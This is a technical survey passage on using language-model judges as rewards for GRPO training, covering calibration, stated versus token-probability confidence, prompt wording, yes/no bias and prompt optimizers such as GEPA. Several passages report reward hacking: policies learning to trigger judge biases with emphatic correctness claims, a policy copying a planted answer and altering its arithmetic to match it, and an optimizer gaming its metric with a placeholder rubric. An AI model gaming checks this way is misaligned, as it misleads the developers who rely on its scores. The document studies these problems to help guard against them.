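A judge can be worse at comparing answers to the same prompt than answers to different prompts. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 rate four answers to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts from 0 to 100. The ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with reference scores overall, but 0.27 after removing each prompt's average. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's ratings. Picking the top-rated answer to each prompt achieved 21.0% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect choice would have achieved.

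The gap between the overall and within-problem correlations was smaller in mathematics. On 512 problems with 32 answers each, labelled right or wrong, the correlations were 0.38 overall and 0.30 within a problem, and picking the top-rated answer achieved 30% of the possible gain. Within-prompt correlation also varied widely between judges. On a shared set of about 500 prompts, it was 0.70 for GPT-5.2 and 0.23 for Llama 3.3 70B. Landesberg did no training, so these figures don't show how much a policy would lose, but GRPO also depends on differences between answers to the same prompt.

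The labelled set should therefore contain several answers per question, sampled from the policy that will be trained. The developer can compute AUROC separately for each question that has both right and wrong answers, then average the results. Adding obviously bad answers to the set makes any judge look better. When Landesberg included answers from a model told to be unhelpful, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at telling similar answers apart.

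The spacing between scores determines how strongly the policy moves toward or away from each answer, though researchers disagree about how much it matters. *GOPO* (2026) discards the original spacing and gives the best answer in a group an advantage of 2, the worst −2, and the rest evenly spaced values in between. The paper argues that this improves on GRPO for tasks without checkable answers, which seems plausible when the size of a score difference means little. But spacing the advantages evenly can magnify noise, as can dividing by the standard deviation, because when a group's scores are nearly equal, the gaps between them may be no larger than the scorer's ordinary error, as *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) points out.

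### Fitting the probability to labels

If a judge ranks well but its numbers are off, a developer can correct them with two constants. Let *g* be the logit gap, as before. The corrected probability is

$$q = \sigma(a g + b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

This method is called Platt scaling. The raw yes-probability is the special case where *a* is 1 and *b* is 0. A value of *a* below 1 pulls extreme scores toward the middle, and a negative *b* makes the judge stricter. The developer chooses the constants that minimize the cross-entropy on labelled answers, as *MARS* (2026) does for a predictor that helps decide when to stop sampling solutions:

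$$L(a, b) = -\sum_i \bigl[\, y_i \log q_i + (1 - y_i)\log(1 - q_i) \,\bigr]$$

Setting the derivatives with respect to *b* and *a* to zero gives two conditions:

$$\sum_i (q_i - y_i) = 0, \qquad \sum_i (q_i - y_i)\, g_i = 0$$

The left-hand condition means the average corrected probability equals the share of correct answers in the sample. The right-hand condition means the remaining errors are uncorrelated with the logit gap. If every correct answer in the sample scores higher than every wrong one, the loss keeps falling as *a* grows and never reaches a minimum, so it is worth adding a small penalty on large values of *a*.

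Suppose the fit gives *a* = 0.5 and *b* = −1. An answer with a logit gap of 4 has a raw yes-probability of 0.98, but its corrected value is σ(0.5 × 4 − 1) = σ(1), or 0.73. This means that answers with this score are right only about three times in four.

Two constants are usually a good choice. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) compared several calibration methods on the combined scores of language-model judges and found Platt scaling the most robust default. Isotonic regression, which fits any non-decreasing step function, overfitted when the scores took only a few distinct values. Sometimes one constant is enough. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) trained a classifier to compare answers with a reference, and dividing its logits by 1.75 (*a* = 0.57, *b* = 0) made it almost perfectly calibrated.

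The constants have to come from the developer's own labels, though. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) took a slope of √3, about 1.73, from earlier work on forecasting questions instead of fitting one. This pushed the probabilities toward the extremes and slightly worsened the Brier score, from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

Zollo and colleagues offer a partial substitute for labels when they are scarce. They sample a second answer to each question, record whether it agrees with the first, and fit the model's confidence score to the chance of agreement. In tests on mathematics and question answering, this considerably reduced calibration error against true correctness. However, agreement doesn't reveal mistakes that a model makes every time. They also calibrated models' confidence in their own answers, so the method would need testing on a separate judge's score.

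### Why fitting cannot fix the ranking

If two answers have logit gaps *g*₁ > *g*₂ and *a* is positive, then *ag*₁ + *b* > *ag*₂ + *b*. The sigmoid function is increasing, so *q*₁ > *q*₂. The order of every pair therefore stays the same, and so does the AUROC. If the judge scores a wrong answer above a right one, no positive *a* and no *b* can reverse that order.

The correction can still change training, because it changes the spacing. With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = −1, a group of four answers changes like this:

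| Logit gap | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw yes-probability | 0.998 | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.500 |
| Corrected probability | 0.881 | 0.731 | 0.500 | 0.269 |
| Advantage, raw | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.20 | −1.69 |
| Advantage, corrected | 1.23 | 0.59 | −0.41 | −1.41 |

The answer with a gap of 2 goes from a small positive advantage to a negative one, and the top answer now gets about twice the advantage of the next-highest one. If the top answer is wrong, the correction makes training worse by rewarding that answer more strongly. This applies to rewards based on the probability; standardizing cancels the correction if the reward is the logit gap.

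Landesberg tested order-preserving calibration on five judges. It raised their overall correlation with the reference scores by about 23% on average, but the gain from picking the top-rated answer fell by only 0.3 percentage points. Adding answer length to the calibration changed the order of the answers, mostly by breaking ties. This raised that gain by 2.6 points, but the judge's preferences between pairs of answers agreed with the reference less often.

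Fitting is most useful when the absolute value of the score matters, such as when a developer sets a threshold for accepting answers. With the constants above, a cutoff at a corrected probability of 0.5 corresponds to a raw yes-probability of 0.88. Fitting also helps when a developer combines scores from several judges, because fitting each judge separately puts lenient and strict judges on the same scale.

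### Token probabilities and stated confidence

A developer could also ask the judge to write down its confidence, for example "85%". Researchers call this verbalized confidence. Studies differ on whether it is better than token probabilities, apparently in part because token probabilities depend heavily on the surrounding prompt.

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, isolated the effect of the preceding text on an answer's token probability. They asked five open models with seven to nine billion parameters to answer questions from four datasets and to state a probability that each answer was correct. They then measured each answer's token probability after different contexts, keeping the answers, stated probabilities and correctness labels fixed. One context was the question alone, and another was the full prompt that had produced the answer, including the request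 for a guess and a probability.

With the bare question, the ECEs of the two kinds of confidence differed by 0.304 on average. Switching to the full prompt changed that difference by 0.287. It also reversed which kind was better calibrated in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. The average AUROC of the token probabilities rose from 0.568 to 0.757, while that of stated confidence stayed at 0.702. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so fitting *a* and *b* could not have produced this improvement.

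The average ECE of the token probabilities barely changed (0.309 and 0.308), but the average token probability rose from 0.149 to 0.732. The models went from underconfident to overconfident by about the same amount, which a developer checking only ECE would have missed. Most of the shift in ranking came from instructing the model to give a short answer, not from asking for a probability. The overall effect also appeared in four larger models of up to 72 billion parameters.

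These token probabilities measure how likely a model is to write a particular answer, so the figures don't apply directly to a judge's probability of "Yes". They are still a reason to measure a judge's calibration with the exact prompt that training will use.

Kim and Kang also ran a test closer to judging, in which they supplied answers and asked the models to state their confidence in them. On average, confidence was only 0.056 higher for a correct answer than for a plausible wrong answer to the same question. It was lower for the correct answer in 22% of pairs and equal in 46%. A reward based on these numbers would often be the same for both answers or higher for the wrong one, although stronger judges may well do better.

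Landesberg found that when a judge compared two answers, its stated probabilities were better calibrated than its token probabilities. On 490 pairs, the average gap between the probability that answer A was better and the outcome was 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. The token probabilities were mostly near 0 or 1, and where they averaged 0.98 for A, A had won 61% of the time. But the stated probabilities did not reliably rank pairs by how likely A was to win. A won 46% of the pairs where they averaged 0.69 and 53% of those where they averaged 0.43, though with so few pairs this could be noise.

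### Stated confidence on newer models

Older advice was to prefer token probabilities to a confidence the model states, mainly because models tend to overstate their confidence and repeat a few round numbers. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Hsiao (2026) argues that this advice is out of date for the strongest commercial models. The study covers up to 18 models on three benchmarks, which test whether text is faithful to its sources and how good summaries and chatbot replies are.

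The judge answers True or False and gives a confidence from 0 to 100, following written guidance on what the numbers mean. Hsiao adds a warning to the judge's prompt that it has been consistently overconfident. Hsiao also has the judge hold a short debate within the same reply, arguing for "True", then for "False", before it decides.

Most of the improvement in calibration came from the warning. On the faithfulness benchmark, it lowered calibration error by 4.5 percentage points for models from early 2025 or before, and by 3.6 points for newer ones. The debate alone hardly changed calibration error, but it made the judge use more of the scale. Together, the warning and the debate lowered the older models' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on true and on false cases) by 1.8 points and raised the newer models' by 0.7.

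The direct comparison with token probabilities covers only four GPT models, because GPT was the only one of the three commercial families that still returned log-probabilities across several releases. It compares stated confidence with G-Eval, which asks for a rating on a fixed scale and averages the possible ratings, weighted by their token probabilities. Hsiao measured how well each method's scores on 1,700 summaries tracked expert ratings, and how much that agreement weakened on qualities the experts disagreed about. The agreement weakened less for G-Eval on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and less for stated confidence on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

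This is reasonable evidence for trying stated confidence on a recent commercial judge of writing quality, but little evidence about a yes-or-no judge of mathematics, because the comparison did not include a yes-probability, and Hsiao left out tasks with checkable answers and did no training. The debate also slows down scoring, as any written analysis does.

### Access to log-probabilities

Often the provider settles the choice. Hsiao lists what the main commercial interfaces returned:

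| Model | Log-probabilities | Most tokens returned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | Yes | 20 |
| o1, GPT-5 | No | None |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | In some configurations | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 20 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | None |
| All Claude models | No | None |

The newest model in this list, GPT-5.4, dates from March 2026, so developers should check the documentation of any model released since. With an open-weight judge, they can read every logit, and the provider can't change or withdraw the judge during a run.

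When only the five most probable tokens are returned and the judge is confident, all five may be forms of "Yes", so the probability of "No" is missing. *MoVa* (2025), which uses language models to label moral values in text, sets the probability of the chosen label to 1 when the other is not among the top twenty. This is adequate for classifying text, but in a reward it creates ties among all the most confident answers and makes the logit gap infinite. A missing token can't be more probable than the last one returned, so the last token's probability is a better estimate. If the fifth token has a probability of 0.001, using 0.001 for "No" gives a finite, slightly low estimate of the logit gap.

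### Ties, instability and other ways to read a judge

Another drawback of written ratings for GRPO is that a judge can rate the same reply differently each time. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judges rate pairs of replies to 5,000 prompts, ten times per reply, with random sampling. Even the most stable judges gave their most common rating for a reply only 70–80% of the time, and some did so only 40–50% of the time.

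Ties were also frequent. On a five-point scale, Llama 3 70B scored the reply that GPT-4 judged better strictly higher in 50.1% of pairs and at least as high in 92.6%, so it tied on about 42%. A ten-point scale reduced ties to about 27%. Finer scales have limited benefit because judges don't use all the values. The GPT-5 judge in Landesberg's study used only about 20 of the 101 available ratings and tied on two thirds of the comparisons.

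Girrbach and colleagues tested three scores that avoid sampling. The simplest is the probability of "yes" when asked whether a reply is good. A probability-weighted rating multiplies each possible rating *n* by its token probability and adds up the results:

$$S = \sum_{n=1}^{10} n\, P(n \mid x, y)$$

If a judge gives a probability of 0.6 to "8" and 0.4 to "9", the reply's score is the weighted average, 8.4, rather than either number. Another option is a probe, a small classifier that reads the judge's internal activations at the point where the judge would write the rating. The probe has to be trained, in this case on pairs of better and worse replies.

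All three give the same score every time for the same input and rarely tie, but they differ in accuracy. The table shows the average share of pairs ranked correctly over ten benchmarks, with ties broken at random for written ratings. It also shows the rank correlation with GPT-5 Mini's ordering of replies from 22 models, which more closely resembles scoring a GRPO group.

| Judge | Pairs, P(yes) | Pairs, weighted | Pairs, written 1–10 | Ordering, P(yes) | Ordering, weighted | Ordering, written 1–10 |
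|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 78% | 64% | 74% | 0.41 | −0.15 | 0.40 |
| Phi-4 | 76% | 80% | 74% | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 80% | 76% | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Selene-1 70B | 74% | 82% | 78% | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.40 |

The weighted rating is best for three of the four judges but fails badly for Qwen3-14B. Girrbach and colleagues write that P(yes) and weighted ratings consistently match or beat written ones, but in their averages P(yes) does so for only two of these four judges. P(yes) also varies by task. On JudgeBench, which mostly tests whether answers are objectively correct, it beat the written rating with all four judges, by 69% to 61% with Qwen3-14B. On long answers to open questions it lost with all four, and with Selene-1 it scored 47% to the written rating's 74%. This makes sense, since a yes-or-no question suits answers that are either right or wrong.

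P(yes) also correlated less with graded quality ratings, because most of its values were close to 0 or 1. This matters less for GRPO, which can still use the order of the answers, but many of the differences between answers are small on the probability scale and more easily affected by noise.

Probes were useful even where the output probabilities weren't. For Qwen3-14B, a probe had a rank correlation of 0.46 with GPT-5 Mini's ordering, against −0.15 for the weighted rating. But that probe was trained on data from the same source as the test prompts, and one trained on other data reached only 0.37. Prometheus, a judge fine-tuned to write ratings, failed most completely. It didn't follow the yes-or-no instruction, and its P(yes) ranked only 7% of pairs correctly. A developer who prints its most probable tokens, as recommended earlier, would notice this before training.

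### When the answers change

A calibration check holds only for the kind of outputs the developer checked. The fitted constants are also specific to the prompt. Kim and Kang fitted Platt scaling to token probabilities in one of two contexts and applied it in the other, keeping the answers the same. In all 20 combinations of model and dataset, the Brier score was worse than with constants fitted in the right context, by an average of 0.128 in one direction of transfer and 0.049 in the other. Rewording the judge instruction may change the verdicts themselves, and it also means the developer has to fit the constants again.

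Training changes the answers even if the prompt stays the same. Bayes' rule shows what this does to the correct probability:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{right} \mid g)}{P(\text{wrong} \mid g)} = \log\frac{P(g \mid \text{right})}{P(g \mid \text{wrong})} + \log\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}$$

Suppose the developer fitted the constants when the policy was right half the time, so the last term was zero. If accuracy rises to 80% and nothing else changes, that term becomes log 4, or 1.39. The answer that had a corrected probability of 0.73 should now get 0.92. Adding 1.39 to *b* fixes this and doesn't change the ranking.

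A change in the other term on the right is more serious. If the policy's wrong answers start to get higher logit gaps, as in judge exploitation, the AUROC measured at the start no longer applies, and the judge can become worse at telling right from wrong. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) dealt with a related problem in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, where they trained a model to predict a judge's scores for its own answers. They reasoned that predictions fitted only before training would describe answers the model no longer produced, so they alternated between improving the answers and refitting the predictions to the judge's scores on recent ones. Refitting keeps the predictions close to the judge's scores, but the developer needs gold labels on answers from the current policy to check whether the judge is still right.

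## Wording the question

Rewording the judge's question can change the yes-probabilities even when the meaning stays the same. If the new wording raises or lowers every score by a similar amount, it makes little difference to GRPO, which compares each answer only with others in its group. If it changes how the answers rank, it changes what the policy learns.

### Shifts and reorderings

Suppose the policy writes four answers to one question, and only the first is right. The table shows the judge's yes-probability for each answer under three invented wordings of the judge's prompt, with the logit gaps in brackets.

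| Wording | Answer 1 (right) | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 (3.5) | 0.92 (2.5) | 0.82 (1.5) | 0.62 (0.5) | 0.83 |
| B | 0.82 (1.5) | 0.62 (0.5) | 0.38 (−0.5) | 0.18 (−1.5) | 0.50 |
| C | 0.92 (2.5) | 0.97 (3.5) | 0.62 (0.5) | 0.82 (1.5) | 0.83 |

Wording B lowers every logit gap by 2. If the reward is the logit gap, A and B give the same advantages: 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. If the reward is the yes-probability, the advantages are 1.02, 0.67, −0.12 and −1.58 under A and 1.32, 0.51, −0.51 and −1.32 under B, so the spacing changes somewhat but the order stays the same.

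Wording C has the same mean as A, but it reverses the order of the first two answers and of the last two. With the logit gap as the reward, a wrong answer gets an advantage of 1.34 and the right one gets 0.45.

With a cutoff of 0.5, B reverses two of A's four verdicts and C reverses none, so a developer who looked only at verdicts would mistakenly worry about B rather than C. Most studies of judge wording record verdicts or ratings, so they show that wording matters but not how much it would affect GRPO.

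### How often rewording changes a verdict

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judges on 880 items, presenting each item under two instructions meant to be equivalent, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" Judges also vary when the prompt stays the same, so the study repeated prompts unchanged and measured how much further agreement fell when the wording changed.

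Rewording yes-or-no questions about facts lowered agreement by 5.7 percentage points on average, and by between 1 and 14 points for individual judges. Agreement fell by 3.4 points when judges chose the more relevant passage, 4.5 when they chose the better reply, and 18.1 when they rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. Much of the last drop comes from the scale, because collapsing the ratings into high and low reduced the drop to 7.4 points. Yes-or-no questions are therefore fairly stable under rewording. Larger judges were not consistently more stable, and the 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 models did about equally well on the factual questions.

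These figures depend on the paired instructions being equivalent, which nobody checked independently. An earlier version of the benchmark, since withdrawn, included an instruction that reversed the meaning of the two replies, which inflated the disagreement for every judge.

In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) report a much larger effect. They gave five judge models an original prompt and four paraphrases of it, on tasks from 12 datasets. Their main measure was Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance would produce. Repeating one prompt gave a kappa of 0.89. Across the five wordings, the average kappa for yes-or-no questions about dialogue was between 0.26 and 0.39, depending on the quality being judged.

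The results may differ from those of *JudgeSense* partly because of the measure, since kappa can be low when nearly all verdicts are the same and the few exceptions differ between wordings. In yes-or-no tasks, the original prompt matched the majority of the five wordings in 94.7% of cases. But the study also reports identical judgments only 32% of the time on these tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the 94.7% figure.

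Subasic and colleagues also checked whether wording changed how a judge ranked four models. Ranks changed in 43% of comparisons between wordings when the judge assessed the correctness of answers to one set of reading questions, but never changed for one set of everyday dialogues. Yet on the three datasets with public human ratings, the original wording's correlation with those ratings was within 0.02 of the best wording's. Wordings can evidently agree with people about equally well on average and still produce different individual judgments.

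In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small GPT models choose the better of two replies to each of ten questions. Each model judged each question 20 times under each of two prompts. The majority verdict changed between prompts for 5 of the 20 model-question pairs. With so few pairs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 47%. The second prompt also added step-by-step instructions, so it changed more than the wording.

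A judge that is steady across rewrites of one instruction may not be steady across rewrites of another. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini was the judge least affected by rewrites of one safety policy and most affected by rewrites of a second.

### How wording changes the probabilities

Li, He and Li (2026) measured yes-probabilities directly in *Beyond Calibration*, though on classification tasks. They gave the open model Qwen3.8-27B 160 items, each with three possible labels, only one of them correct. For each label, they asked whether it was the correct one and, separately, whether it was not. The two rescaled yes-probabilities should sum to one, but their sum differed from one by 0.293 on average. The model answered "no" to both questions in 196 of the 480 pairs and "yes" to both in 4.

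The average miss was 0.477 for one label and only 0.105 for another, so a constant shift doesn't fully explain it. Li and colleagues also asked about the opposite of each label in two ways, as "not X" and as "either Y or Z". The two wordings should have the same yes-probability, but they differed by 0.106 on average.

When the same model wrote its probabilities as numbers, the miss fell to 0.122 and the lean reversed toward "yes", with "yes" to both questions in 47 pairs and "no" to both in 10. So some of the inconsistency comes from reading the probability from the first token. None of these studies measures how often rewording changes the ranking of several answers to the same question, so a developer has to test that directly.

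### A pull toward one reply

A judge may favour either "Yes" or "No" regardless of what it is judging, although this is often called yes-bias. *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) found a moderate lean toward "No" in 12 open models, on questions where "Yes" and "No" were right equally often.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, distinguishes four sources of such a pull:

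- **Position:** the model favours the option printed first, or the one printed last.
- **Label:** it favours one label, such as A over B.
- **Answer word:** it favours the word "yes" or the word "no".
- **Verdict:** it favours affirming over rejecting, whatever word or label expresses this.

An ordinary yes-or-no question mixes these together, because "Yes" is both a word and an affirmative verdict, and often comes first. Huang starts to separate them by asking opposite questions. Suppose a judge says "yes" 80% of the time when asked whether an answer is correct, and 40% of the time when asked whether it is incorrect. It accepts the answer 80% of the time under one question and 60% under the other. Writing *p*₊ and *p*₋ for these two rates,

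$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1 = 0.40, \qquad b = p_+ - p_- = 0.20$$

Here *z* is the judge's assessment of the answer, from −1 (certain rejection) to 1 (certain acceptance), and *b* is its bias toward "yes".

The developer then repeats both questions with "No" printed before "Yes". If *b* falls from 0.20 to 0.10, half the difference (0.05) comes from position, and the average of the two values (0.15) comes from the answer word or the verdict. To separate the effect of the word from that of the verdict, Huang replaces "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and varies which label means which verdict.

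The experiment covered 20 moral dilemmas, ten commercial models and 1.35 million sampled answers. With thinking turned off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of −0.91 toward "no", almost the strongest possible. The word accounted for −0.70 and position for −0.21, while the bias toward either verdict was close to zero. GPT-5.6-Luna, with no reasoning, had an overall bias of only −0.08, but with neutral labels it favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42. Its bias toward affirming may have been offset by a bias against the word "yes", so a test that only reverses the question would not have detected it.

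Huang found the largest biases on moral dilemmas where a model was nearly undecided. A constant shift in the logit gap would produce this pattern. Adding 1 to the gap raises a yes-probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but 0.99 only to 0.996. The biases may be quite different in size for a judge of mathematics.

A judge bias that depends on how an answer is written is more dangerous in a reward than a constant bias, because the policy can learn to trigger it. Rentschler and Roberts suspect this happened late in their long runs, when wrong solutions began to include emphatic claims that they were correct.

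### Removing the pull

The most useful correction for GRPO is to ask the negated question as well. Suppose the logit gap for "Is the answer correct?" is *u* + *c*, where *u* is the judge's opinion of the answer and *c* is its pull toward "yes". For "Is the answer incorrect?" the gap is then −*u* + *c*, and half the difference between the two removes the pull:

$$\frac{g_+ - g_-}{2} = \frac{(u + c) - (-u + c)}{2} = u$$

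This works even if *c* varies from one answer to the next, so it can correct the order within a group. But it requires the pull to be the same under both questions and the judge to handle negation well. Qwen3.8-27B answered "no" to both questions in 196 pairs, which casts doubt on both assumptions. The form of the negation also matters, because a question such as "Is it not correct that...?" can seem to invite agreement. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) uses "Is it true that" and "Is it false that" to keep the two forms symmetrical.

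Swapping the answer labels removes only the judge's bias towards one letter, not any bias towards answering "correct". One prompt tells the judge to reply A for correct and B for incorrect, and a second prompt reverses the letters. Averaging the logit gap in favour of "correct" over the two prompts cancels the letter bias.

A developer can also estimate the pull toward yes or no by replacing the content with a filler such as "N/A", then subtract the resulting logit gap from every score. Bhatt and Ivanova compared this method with subtracting each reply's average log-probability over 100 questions, balanced between the two correct replies. On four yes-or-no datasets, the filler method raised the accuracy of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B by 7 to 12 percentage points, and subtracting the averages raised it by 7 to 29. The instruction-tuned version, which is closer to a typical judge, gained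 at most 3 points from the filler method and 6 from the averages.

Both methods change only the constant *b* from Platt scaling, so they can't reorder the responses in a GRPO group and mainly help with verdict rewards and acceptance thresholds. They are also specific to the prompt. When Bhatt and Ivanova applied average-based corrections from one prompt format to another, only 65 of 624 transfers kept at least 80% of the improvement in both accuracy and bias.

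Averaging over several paraphrases of the question can change how the answers rank. In the earlier example, averaging the logit gaps from wordings A and C gives 3, 3, 1 and 1. The first two answers still score higher than the last two, as they did under both wordings, but the answers within each pair, which the two wordings ranked differently, now tie. Averaging doesn't remove any bias that all the wordings share.

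In Subasic and colleagues' study, ratings averaged over five wordings correlated with human ratings at 0.54 to 0.55 on three datasets, compared with 0.42 to 0.49 for the original wording. They caution that part of the gain may come from judging repeatedly, since they didn't test five runs of the same prompt. Using five wordings also requires five scores per answer, but this adds little computation with a local judge if the question comes after the answer in the prompt, because the judge can process the answer once and reuse the result.

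### The question decides what the policy learns

Sometimes a developer should change what the question is about. Rentschler and Roberts put the true answer in each GSM8K problem during training, then replaced it with a random answer at test time. They wanted to see whether the policy, a four-billion-parameter model, would solve the problem or justify the number it was given.

A policy trained with "Is the answer correct?" and one trained with a program that checked answers both relied heavily on the planted answer, so the problem wasn't simply a poor judge. In training, the planted answer was always right, and copying it always earned a high reward. The judge's prompt also included the planted answer, so the judge could approve a solution by comparing the numbers without following the reasoning.

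In one example from the paper, a program had 60 downloads in its first month, three times as many in its second, and 30% fewer than that in its third, for a total of 366. The planted answer was 540. One solution calculated 366, then changed the third month's figure from 126 to 300 to reach 540.

Rentschler and Roberts trained another policy with a question about whether the whole solution leads logically from the problem to an answer, "even if it does not match the correct answer". That policy got more than 80% of the test problems right despite the planted numbers. With the new question, the judge assesses the reasoning and is also told to tolerate disagreement with the planted answer. The experiment doesn't show which of these mattered more. A labelled sample in which the planted answers are always right would not have revealed the difference between the two questions, because copying and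 solving give the same final answer there.

A second question controlled length: "Is the length of the solution between 200 and 500 characters?" Language models count characters poorly, so the prompt included the count and the judge only had to compare numbers. Adding this reward to the one for correctness nearly halved the average length, with no significant loss of accuracy. The solutions used denser mathematical notation and less prose. A few lines of code could have scored the length just as well, so the result mainly shows that rewards from two questions can be combined when the judge has the facts it needs.

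A question that rewards one quality can also make another worse. In a third experiment, Rentschler and Roberts trained a policy to answer questions about a passage. They rewarded it for matching the known answer and added judge questions about whether its answer relied on the passage. With the judge questions, accuracy was 70.4% instead of 61.8% on a test where passages contradict common knowledge. But average accuracy on ordinary reading questions was 57.0% instead of 62.1%, mostly because of a large drop on one dataset.

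### Comparing wordings before training

A developer can test wordings without training anything:

1. Write four or five equivalent wordings and one negated version. Check what "yes" means in each. An instruction to solve the problem first is a different judging method and needs a separate comparison.
2. Score the labelled sample from the calibration check with all of them. If the policy could succeed by a shortcut, such as copying a number from the prompt, add answers that take it and are wrong.
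3. For each wording, compute accuracy at a fixed cutoff and the average AUROC within questions.
4. For each pair of wordings, compute the average absolute difference in yes-probability and the rank correlation within each group of answers. Reverse the negated version's scores first.
5. Count ties. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) uses the share of answer pairs in a group with equal rewards, and the share of groups in which every reward is equal.

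*AlienBench* (2026), which tests the novelty of models' outputs, uses the two measures in step 4 to compare rewordings of its task prompt. A high rank correlation with a large difference indicates that the rewording shifted the scores but mostly kept their order. In the example at the start of this section, wordings A and B differ by 0.33 on average but have a rank correlation of 1. A and C differ by only 0.12, but their rank correlation is 0.6. Correlations from single groups of four are very coarse, so the average over many questions is the useful measure.

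Any of the wordings will do if they all rank answers alike. If they don't, they can be compared by within-question AUROC, which measures how often each wording scores a right answer above a wrong one. When the differences are too small to separate from noise, averaging across the wordings is safer than picking the one with the highest score. The best score among many wordings is partly luck, which is a bigger problem when a program searches through hundreds of them.

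## Tuning the judge instruction on labelled examples

A prompt optimizer is a program that searches for a better instruction by testing candidates on labelled examples. For a judge, the examples are answers that people or a trusted checker have already marked right or wrong. The search changes only the judge's instruction. Most optimizers repeat this cycle:

1. Run the judge with the current instruction on a batch of labelled answers.
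2. Score how well its replies agree with the labels.
3. Show another language model the instruction and the judge's mistakes, and ask for a rewrite.
4. Test the rewrite on labelled answers that the rewriting model hasn't seen, and keep it if it scores better.

Suppose the judge accepts the wrong answer of 12% in Carol's problem, and the feedback is that the solution divides minutes by hours. The rewriting model might add "Check that quantities are in the same units before dividing", which would help with other problems too. Or it might add "Be suspicious of an answer of 12%", which fixes only this example and is the kind of rewrite step 4 is meant to catch.

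The agreement score should count malformed replies as errors. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), Wahi describes an optimizer that replaced a judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote prose without ratings, and the scoring program filled in a default of 3 out of 5 each time. Because 3 was closer to the human average than the judge's usual 4s and 5s, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the optimizer kept the placeholder. With a yes-probability, the same problem arises when an instruction leaves little probability on either "Yes" or "No", so the score should count those cases as errors too.

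### How GEPA rewrites an instruction

GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) is a widely used optimizer, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues introduced in *GEPA* (2025). The developer supplies a starting instruction, a scoring function that can also return written feedback, and a budget of model runs. GEPA divides the labelled data into a feedback set and a selection set, and starts a pool that contains only the original instruction. In each round, it:

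1. picks an instruction from the pool and runs it on a small batch from the feedback set;
2. gives a language model the outputs, scores and written feedback, and asks for a revised instruction;
3. runs the revision on the same batch and discards it if the score hasn't improved;
4. otherwise scores the revision on the whole selection set and adds it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the instruction with the highest average score on the selection set.

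The "Pareto" part of GEPA is how it picks an instruction to revise. It keeps every instruction that has the best score on at least one example, unless another instruction does at least as well on every example and better on some. It then chooses among the remaining instructions at random, favouring those that are best on more examples. If one instruction makes the judge good at catching unit errors and another makes it good at catching skipped steps, GEPA can revise either, whereas always revising the one with the higher average would abandon the other. On four tasks with Qwen3-8B, GEPA's selection method raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the current best.

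Across six tasks, GEPA raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 45.2% to 54.9%, while training the model's weights with GRPO raised it to 48.9%. Instructions tuned for Qwen3-8B also improved GPT-4.1 Mini by 9.0 points, so the gains weren't specific to one model. However, the tasks included competition mathematics and answering questions from several documents, and none involved judging another model's answers.

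### Tuning judges in use and in training

*PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) applies GEPA and four other tuning methods to judges already in service. A controller decides when to retune, a dispatcher chooses the method, a sample selector chooses the labelled examples, and an optimizer updates the instruction. One of the methods, Rubric Synthesis, changes only the scoring rubric. A stronger model writes six new rubrics and six revisions of the current one. The optimizer tests these twelve and the current rubric on the same batch and keeps the one that does best.

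Kleinkop and colleagues tested this on shop chatbot conversations that people had rated from 1 to 5. In some runs, the distribution of human scores changed abruptly partway through. Just before one such change, a GPT-5.4-nano judge tuned with Rubric Synthesis had a 58% lower error than with its initial instruction. Just after the change, its error was 12% higher than with the initial instruction, and two more rounds of tuning brought it to 25% lower. They note that this looks like specialization to the earlier examples, but they haven't shown that overfitting is the cause. Retuning whenever recent errors rose above a threshold, instead of on a fixed schedule, cut the overall error from 0.53 to 0.47 at the most responsive setting.

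*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI used a tuned grader in training. The grader answered narrow yes-or-no questions about each reply, such as whether it contained an apology or judgmental language, and its token probabilities became part of the reward. The researchers labelled 518 replies and adjusted the grader's prompts by hand until its answers matched the labels. They then fitted weights for the probabilities so that the total reward, which also included an ordinary reward model's score, ranked better replies above worse ones.

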